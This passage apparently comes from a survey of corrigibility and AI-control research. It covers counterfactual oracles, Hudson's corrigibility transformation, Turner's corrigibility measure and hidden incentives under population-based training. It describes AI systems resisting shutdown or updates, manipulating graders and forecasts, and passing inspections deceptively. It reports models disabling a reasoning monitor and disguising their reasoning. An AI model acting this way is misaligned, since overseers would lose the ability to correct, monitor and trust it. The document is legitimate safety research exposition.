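The counterfactual oracle forecasts a price of 100. People read the forecast 99% of the time, and when they do, the price becomes 110. The forecast is right if nobody reads it, but 10 too low when people do. Readers who know how the market reacts can work out the actual price from the forecast, but others will be misled.

An oracle that earned its reward from the forecasts people read would say 120, the only self-fulfilling forecast in this example. Where there are several, such an oracle could choose between them. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes worry that it would steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, which might be a world where everybody is dead.

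Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which the forecast was not published, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when forecasts were published, because it still forecast what each company would have earned without a published forecast.

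The question also has to be answered in the world where the erasure happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The AI's answer is useful only if people go on to test the treatment after an erasure.

### How a rare event can determine the usual behaviour

In Harms's repaired measure, cases where the seen values matched the order could be so rare that they hardly affected the score. Erasures can be equally rare, but only they count towards the oracle's score, so the highest-scoring forecast is the same whether erasures happen 1% of the time or always. If the designers also rewarded accuracy in the other 99% of cases, the best forecast in the price example would be about 119.2, and the erasures would make almost no difference.

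Rare erasures make training slower. If the oracle needs 1,000 scored forecasts to learn, and the system erases 1% of them, it has to make about 100,000 forecasts. Erasing 10% would reduce this to 10,000, but people would lose one forecast in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that people can ask several questions in one episode. With 100 questions per episode and a 1% erasure rate, 1,000 episodes would include about ten erased episodes, which would provide about 1,000 scored forecasts.

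Holtman avoids losing answers by having the erasures happen only in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. In the learning world, they can read every answer. The learning system therefore has to extrapolate how people would react to a blank screen, which never occurs naturally in its record. Holtman interprets real erasures as a type of exploration that provides the missing data. He also suggests using occasions when people received the answer to a different question, since they may learn no more about the current question from that answer than from a blank screen.

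### Whether the AI can tell which case it is in

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano applies random selection to machine learning more generally. After a system decides each case, a random process determines whether that case becomes training data. If the system can't predict the selection, it can't behave differently in the selected cases. Christiano therefore argues that a system that behaves well on its training data must also behave well elsewhere. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) points out that an erasure is the selection of an episode for training.

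This guarantee applies to the system's answers, but not to what happens when people read them. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 100 in both erased and unerased episodes, but the forecast moves the price only in the unerased ones.

The guarantee also fails if the oracle can predict erasures. Whenever it knew that people would read its answer, every possible answer would earn 0, including one that led to its release, so the reward would not determine which answer it gave.

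This makes randomisation harder to use against a side channel. Suppose the kitchen's designers cover the camera at 1% of dinners and score only those. The kitchen can detect that the picture is blank, so the designers never score how it responds to visible faces. Showing it a random diner's face instead would have the same weakness as Harms's repaired measure, because the face would rarely match the order in the scored dinners. Erasures avoid this problem because they happen after the oracle has answered, whereas a side channel informs the AI before it acts.

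The oracle may still know that people will almost certainly read its answer. Rubi and Johannes distinguish this oracle, which aims to predict the erased world anyway, from one that believes nobody will read its answer. The difference resembles that between ignoring human values and being unable to infer them. They think an oracle unaware of its influence would be safer but harder to build. Such an oracle might work out that it exists from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

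### Influence over the erased episodes

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic grader. In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical system and that making it hard to hack raises the same problems as confining the oracle. Dai suggested that the risk would be much smaller if the system only stored the answer and measured its distance from the true value. Christiano replied that ordinary training would not favour hacking, so the danger was in what the trained system ended up aiming for.

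Dai then realised that even an oracle that aimed for an accurate answer might try to change the event it was predicting. He thought designers needed an oracle that minimises its error on the assumption that it can't influence the outcome. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure whether training could reliably produce it.

The oracle would also have a reason to influence the erasures. If it scores −(F − o)² in erased episodes and 0 in all others, it would gain by preventing erasures, because −(F − o)² is never positive. If the score in erased episodes is always positive, it would gain by causing them. The fixed shutdown reward created the same dilemma. The oracle design avoids it only if the oracle can't influence the random choice.

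Other oracles can also influence an erased episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the original oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the other oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes warn that people might do this inadvertently by rephrasing the question. They also describe a case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each run a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. An erasure at one company then leaves the other's forecast in circulation.

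We can see the effect in the price example. Suppose companies A and B each erase 1% of their forecasts independently, and the share price responds as before to whichever forecast people can read. When A erases its forecast, people still read B's forecast, b, 99% of the time. A's best forecast is therefore:

a = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (60 + 0.5b)

The same formula applies to B with A and B swapped, and the two forecasts settle at about 119.6. Both oracles have the counterfactual reward, but their forecasts end up close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 120. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that coordination could prevent this kind of problem. If the two companies used the same random number to decide when to erase, neither forecast would be available in an erased episode, and both oracles would forecast 100.

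An oracle may also look beyond the current episode. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that cares about its total accuracy over many questions could distort its answers so that people ask easier questions later. Dai worries that an oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will seize control of its training data or reward, and give answers that benefit whoever it expects to be in control. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle might treat its own dangerous answer as evidence that similar oracles have already given such answers. Those earlier answers would make it more likely that something frees the oracle before it shuts down.

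### Rewarding an agent as if it could refuse updates

Hudson uses predictions about a hypothetical situation to make agents accept changes to their goals. He treats shutdown as a special case of such a change. In the hypothetical situation, the agent can refuse any update at no cost. Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an existing goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. When the agent chooses an action, reward it immediately with the total future reward that it expects under the original goal. Give it no concern for later rewards. The agent then has no need to preserve its goal in order to collect those rewards, but it still scores higher for actions that prevent updates, because they raise the expected total.
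2. Let the agent accept or refuse updates as part of each action. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to pay for another way of preventing them.
3. Reward each action as if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it did. The agent is now indifferent between accepting and refusing.
4. Add a bonus, δ, for accepting.

If Q(s, a, refuse) is the expected total under the original goal when the agent takes action a in state s and refuses updates, the new rewards are:

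R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

Suppose a task is worth 100 (the numbers here are not from Hudson). Half the time, the principal sends an update that would reduce the task's value to 0 under the original goal. The agent can block the update channel, losing 1 in value, and δ is 5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally, refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
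| Block the channel, refuse updates | 99 | 99 |
| Block the channel, accept updates | 99 | 104 |
| Work normally, accept updates | 50 | 105 |

The agent works normally and accepts updates. It would do the same with any positive bonus, since the bonus is equally large whether or not the agent blocks the channel. Utility indifference also compensates an agent for being shut down, but the agent receives Hudson's reward before the action takes effect, so it can't increase that reward by using the action to change its goal or predictions.

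### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels could not change its goal. He proves that the transformation makes any "basic" goal corrigible. A goal is basic if an agent with that goal doesn't value the goal's survival for its own sake.

Another part of the theorem is that, until the first update, the transformed agent performs as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. This part requires the agent's goal to affect its surroundings only through its actions. The condition fails if people treat an agent differently because of its goal, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.

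If an action blocks updates and has no downside for the agent, the transformed agent has no reason to avoid it. Hudson therefore recommends designing the channel so that disrupting it has a downside. He also notes that an agent could prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, or do serious damage before anyone requests an update.

The hypothetical situation can also create problems. The agent plans as if no update will take effect, so it doesn't prepare for one unless its original goal rewards preparation. It also scores its actions by what would happen after a refusal. If people would respond to a refused update by cutting the power, the agent would gain by protecting its power supply in advance, even though it would actually accept the update. Taylor described a similar problem, in which an AI tries to prevent resistance that would occur only if its shutdown button had failed.

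Hudson's guarantee covers only the designated channels, which designers can define as broadly as they like. The theorem applies to cutting the power only if that is one of those channels. In his first experiment, the intended behaviour even includes disabling an undesignated shutdown signal.

### Agents that the AI creates

An agent that accepts updates could still build another agent that doesn't. To prevent this, Hudson lets the original agent hypothetically refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, so that making them corrigible doesn't count as a loss. He then penalizes any action that creates an agent that is incorrigible or might create incorrigible agents in turn. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest expected totals, so that no gain from an incorrigible agent could outweigh it. If those totals range from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 is enough.

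Hudson proves that this makes corrigibility pass from one generation of agents to the next. The proof assumes that designers already know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't offer a general way to identify these actions, but suggests that for now designers could penalise training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

### Using real refusals in training

Designers usually can't calculate Q exactly, so Hudson has the AI learn to predict it. When nobody sends an update, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the AI can learn about both from either one. When somebody sends an update, the AI needs some experience of refusing it. Hudson suggests providing this during training, either by having acceptance work only some of the time or by giving refusals a small chance of taking effect.

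These rare refusals are useful only if the AI's prediction is conditional on a refusal working, just as the oracle's reward is conditional on an erasure. In the example above, suppose refusals take effect 1% of the time and the AI instead learns the average result of all its attempts to refuse. Working normally then appears to be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, while blocking the channel still appears to be worth 99, so the transformed agent would block the channel.

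The predictor could also manipulate the agent by making it choose actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains when the agent chooses an action with more predictable results.

### Hudson's three experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two squares to reach a goal worth 32. Each square had a 90% chance of shutting it down, and the agent could disable each one by pressing a button. One square was a designated shutdown channel, whose signals most of the agents could also refuse. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the other square. He trained five kinds of agents, each with 64 random seeds. When both squares were initially active, the results were:

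| Agent | Disabled the designated channel | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 11% | 6% |
| Extra reward of 2 for accepting shutdown | 11% | 6% |
| Extra reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 11% | 9% |
| Unable to refuse | 63% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3% | 89% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown almost every time they received a signal, and they reached the goal in every run where the designated channel was inactive. Agents that couldn't refuse often disabled the channel instead, so they still had an incentive to resist.

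An agent with an extra reward of 128 should also have preferred shutdown to a goal worth 32. It rarely learned to, perhaps because all the agents had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown. The comparison may therefore partly reflect how easily an agent can learn from each reward in the 1,024 training episodes that followed.

In the second experiment, agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking supervised unripe fruit had a 90% chance of triggering an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agents to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised, and to accept any update. He ran the experiment with 32 seeds and tested each agent in 1,024 environments at each of three fruit densities.

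Transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how common fruit was, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.3 pieces on average where fruit was most common, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. A large extra reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation when fruit was common (96% acceptance), but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

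The third experiment tested three language models on 64 programming problems, without further training. The models could pass the tests only by cheating, and the prompt told them to do so. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time if they had that option. They also tried to disguise their reasoning in 17% of cases.

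Hudson then replaced this goal with an instruction telling the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The models disabled it only 1% of the time and almost never disguised their reasoning. They still cheated in 92% of cases, which was intended because the transformation preserves the original goal.

The result shows that the models could follow the new goal, but the prompt directly told them not to disable the monitor. The result doesn't show whether training on the transformed reward would produce the same behaviour. Hudson expects training to make the behaviour more robust and leaves testing this to future experiments.

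## When the world changes the policy

An agent that accepts an update then runs a different policy. Most of the selection models described so far have no arrow from the world to the policy, because they treat the policy as fixed before anything else happens. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, defined a measure based on this missing arrow and called it policy-modification corrigibility.

### Counting the policies a principal can install

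In Turner's model, a human and an AI both act at each step. One fixed rule then determines the next state of the world, and another, the policy modification function f, determines each player's next policy:

next AI policy = f(current AI policy, state, human's action, AI's action)

The same function gives the human's next policy, so the AI's actions can change that policy too. Neither player controls f, which is a feature of the environment. Turner doesn't assume that either player is trying to maximise anything.

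His measure is the greatest possible mutual information between the human's policy now and the AI's policy at a later time n:

corrigibility = max I(human's policy at t ; AI's policy at n), given the state and the AI's policy at t

Mutual information, I, is the average number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the policies the human could think of.

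For example, suppose the principal of the pizza-and-cake kitchen has a terminal for replacing its lookup table. There are sixteen possible tables. If the principal is equally likely to install any of them, tomorrow's table provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about which of sixteen policies the principal followed.

| What happens | Tables the principal can bring about | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal installs the requested table | 16 | 4 bits |
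| The terminal offers only "follow the slip" and "follow the face" | 2 | 1 bit |
| The AI disables the terminal first | 1 | 0 bits |
| The terminal installs the reverse of the requested table, with pizza and cake swapped | 16 | 4 bits |
| The AI kills the principal just before installing the requested table | 16 | 4 bits |

Turner admits the problems in the last two rows. A high score means the principal has many ways to change the AI, but not that the AI becomes what the principal asked for or that the principal survives the change. The measure also ignores how much effort a correction takes, and it counts trivial changes, such as edits to rows that never come up.

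An AI that obeys every order but whose policy nobody can change scores 0, because the measure compares policies rather than actions. Harms's measure instead gives a perfectly obedient AI a high score whether or not anyone could retrain it.

In Turner's example, a human and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue. The AI's score falls if it forces a colour, disables the terminal or manipulates the human in a way that overrides any attempted correction. Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the human presumably has policies that ignore it. By the same reasoning, an AI could tell any lie without lowering its score, as long as the human was able to ignore it. Turner considers the measure hard to calculate and unsafe for a capable AI to maximise. He offers it as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution.

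The function f specifies which policy comes next but not why. In practice, a company usually replaces an AI's policy because another one produced better results, so the next policy depends on how the world responds to the AI's actions. A different kind of diagram can represent this.

### A node for the rule behind each variable

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a second layer to the causal diagram. Each ordinary variable gets a new parent, called a mechanism variable, that determines how the variable depends on its other causes. The mechanism variable holds the probabilities for a chance event and the decision rule for a decision. Arrows between mechanism variables show what an agent takes into account when it chooses its rule.

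*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses these mechanised diagrams to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. The following table shows what happens if somebody changes the ice or the position of the cheese.

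| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Finds cheese going right | Finds cheese going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that learned about each change would go right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. The mechanised diagram therefore has arrows from the ice and cheese mechanisms to the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse always went right, the diagram would have neither arrow and the mouse would not count as an agent, even though going right is the best choice in the original setting.

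The same kind of experiment can distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such adaptation to test whether a system is trying to influence something or does so by accident.

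The mouse can adapt only if it learns about a change before settling on a rule. Hammond and colleagues call such a change a pre-policy intervention. They call a change made after the agent has chosen its policy a post-policy intervention. For example, if somebody moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right.

Cutting an arrow in the selection model combines both kinds of intervention. The designers remove the arrow before choosing the policy, but the arrow is back in the real world, where the policy can no longer adapt to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. The extended framework could describe an AI whose policy was chosen without the arrow and a principal who knows the arrow exists.

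Arrows between decision rules can also form loops, so the diagram may not determine a single policy. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university and an automated system that decides whether to hire the worker. Each responds as well as possible to the other's rule. There are three kinds of stable outcome, in which the worker's average payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5. An observer who sees the worker go to university can rule out only the first, but one who knows that the worker's rule is always to go can also rule out the second. Observers therefore learn less from one action than from the rule behind it, which also makes it hard to judge an AI's policy from a few examples of its behaviour.

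### Whether a trained policy is an agent

Whether a machine counts as an agent under this definition depends on whether we include the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat connected to a heater. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

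A policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

Harms's assumption that the policy comes before everything else fits a policy that engineers install once and never change, because nothing that happens during deployment affects that policy. If the engineers keep training the AI on what happens then, the assumption is false.

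The choice of variables also affects what counts as the decision. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. In a diagram that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision, but the thermometer becomes the decision if we leave the blueprint out. Likewise, a diagram of a deployed AI may show a fixed policy only because it leaves out the people who will retrain the AI.

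### How retraining restores a cut arrow

When a simple learning algorithm repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from its winnings, the world affects its policy. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. Kenton and colleagues merge the rounds into a single diagram and represent this dependence as an arrow from the mechanism that determines the winnings to the algorithm's policy.

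They then apply the idea to a recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a safer design. Real clicks depend on opinions that the recommendations may have changed, so the designers reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the ordinary diagram, no chain of arrows runs from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the reward, so the recommender seems to have no incentive to influence those opinions.

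In practice, designers often fit the user model to past clicks. If people had reacted differently to past recommendations, the fitted model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different policy. The mechanised diagram therefore contains a chain of arrows from the way people's opinions change, through the predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. By the test of adaptation, the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

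The two-day recommender from the discussion of path-specific objectives is an example of this. Its users click on sport 60% of the time. They click on gossip 50% of the time at first, and 90% once they have seen gossip. If the recommender is scored as if tastes never changed, it shows sport on both days.

Suppose its designers also show gossip on both days to a small random group, and later refit the user model to everybody's clicks. The group clicks on gossip 50% of the time on the first day and 90% on the second. The refitted model, which still treats tastes as fixed, therefore estimates interest in gossip at 70%.

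| Expected clicks over two days | Sport both days | Gossip both days |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Refitted model | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Real users | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The refitted model has no arrow from articles to tastes, but the recommender now shows gossip on both days, just as it would if it were rewarded for changing people's tastes. The designers could avoid this by fitting the model only to first-day clicks, but only while the service has users whose tastes it hasn't already changed.

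Kenton and colleagues conclude that ordinary diagrams reliably show an agent's incentives only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. They note that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way of predicting clicks, closer to the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues later described. The original diagram doesn't show which method the designers use, although the system's safety depends on it.

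New data can restore some cut causal arrows more easily than others. Holtman's stop-button agent relearns its predictions at every step, but its designers fixed the rule that leaves the button's mode out of the planning world, so retraining the predictions doesn't restore the arrow that this rule removes.

Choosing between finished versions of an AI can have the same effect as retraining. Suppose a company tries two versions that score equally in a selection model where the AI can't influence the shutdown button. One writes plain reports, and the principal interrupts half of its tasks. The other happens to write soothing reports, and the principal interrupts only 10%. If a finished task is worth 100 and an interrupted one 0, the versions average 50 and 90. A company that keeps the more productive version selects for soothing reports, even though neither version's score rewarded them.

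### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this kind of selection in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own later inputs, as when a recommender changes its users. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, even though acting on it would improve performance.

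In one experiment, an agent chooses in each round between cooperating and defecting, and its reward also depends on its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the effect of each move on the next reward should not have influenced what they learned. As intended, the agents almost always learned to defect.

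The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards had not changed. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

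The result makes sense because the two levels of training compare different things. The inner level compares moves that follow the same previous move, and defecting earns 0.5 more. The outer level compares whole learners, and one that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers had excluded future rewards from the score for individual moves, but those rewards still affected which learners the outer level selected.

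Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. One is that the outer level rewards results over a longer period. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over each interval, the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of one round. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to receive the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table. The same correlation misled Q-learning, which has no outer level, in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers fixed the starting state and gave the agent an artificial memory of having defected. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

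A second experiment used a system that only makes predictions, in this case of two random numbers that each average 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions of 0 give a total expected squared error of 2. Dishonestly predicting just over 0.5 for the second number in every round adds 0.25 to its error but removes the first number's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary training produced honest predictions, but population-based training often produced dishonest ones.

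The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits another learner. In both experiments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacements after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The last experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and those who liked its choices used the service more. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up its training. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. Context swapping didn't help, perhaps because the copies of the environment soon contained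 different users who needed different recommendations.

Population-based training increased the drift caused by recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced the drift caused by less accurate ones, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem. But the researchers built the drift into the simulation, and the recommender was a network with a single hidden layer. The experiments show that an extra level of selection can restore an incentive that designers thought they had removed, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

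### An agent that is part of the world

In these experiments, the learners knew nothing about the process that selected them. A more capable AI might understand that training produced its policy and that people may replace it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that standard theories of rational choice don't describe such an agent.

"Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen and can hold all of it in his head. He can choose the best sequence of button presses without thinking about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, she can change herself, and no clear boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else. She may be able to work out what she will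 choose, just as she might work out any other fact about the world.

A selection model with an uncaused policy treats the AI like Alexei, Demski and Garrabrant's example of an agent that is separate from its environment. They illustrate a problem this can hide with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Suppose the agent already knows that it will take the $10. To evaluate the other option, it needs the expected value given that it takes the $5. But that event has probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero.

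An agent that reasons by logical proof can make a worse mistake. For example, it might search for proofs about what each choice would bring, and take the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 is better. One statement it could try to prove is "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. If the statement were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true.
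3. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a statement with this property is provable.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true.

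Designers of a selection model can reply that they are writing a specification, which need not describe where the policy came from. They can rank the kitchen's sixteen tables by supposing that the kitchen runs each one in turn. Even if they already know which table they will install, they don't divide by zero, because they set the policy by intervention instead of conditioning on it. They can do this because they are outside their model, as Alexei is outside his game.

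Leaving out the policy's causes can be useful. For example, Holtman's input-terminal agent plans as if no updates will come, so it has no direct incentive to block them.

This reply works if the designers choose a policy from outside, install it and leave it alone. It doesn't cover an AI that chooses its own later policy, for instance by rewriting itself or building a successor. Such an AI has to compare policies while being part of the world it is reasoning about, as Emmy does. Demski and Garrabrant list corrigibility among the open problems of embedded agency for a similar reason. An agent that builds a more capable successor needs it to accept correction, even though the successor has an incentive to resist.

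The reply also fails if a policy can affect the world other than through the AI's actions. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents, A and B. A's action affects B's reward but not A's own, which depends on what B does. Once B has chosen a policy, nothing A does can change A's reward. But if B chooses its policy in response to A's, A can gain by having a different policy. Their method assumes that agents don't exploit this, and they leave open which agents would learn to.

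An AI is in A's position if its designers inspect its policy before deciding how much freedom to give it. A score that counts only the effects of the AI's actions leaves out what the AI could gain from a policy that looks trustworthy. If the AI understands the inspection and has any influence over its own training, it may use that influence to pass the inspection.

Retraining creates a further gap, because the AI's actions today affect the data that will shape its future policy. The objective still ranks those actions, but it doesn't specify what the AI will eventually learn from that data.

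Finally, if a fault disables the terminal, the kitchen's designers lose all 4 bits of control under Turner's measure. If the kitchen is scored as if its table could never change, it has no reason to report the fault, just as the compensated agent had no reason to fix a loose wire.
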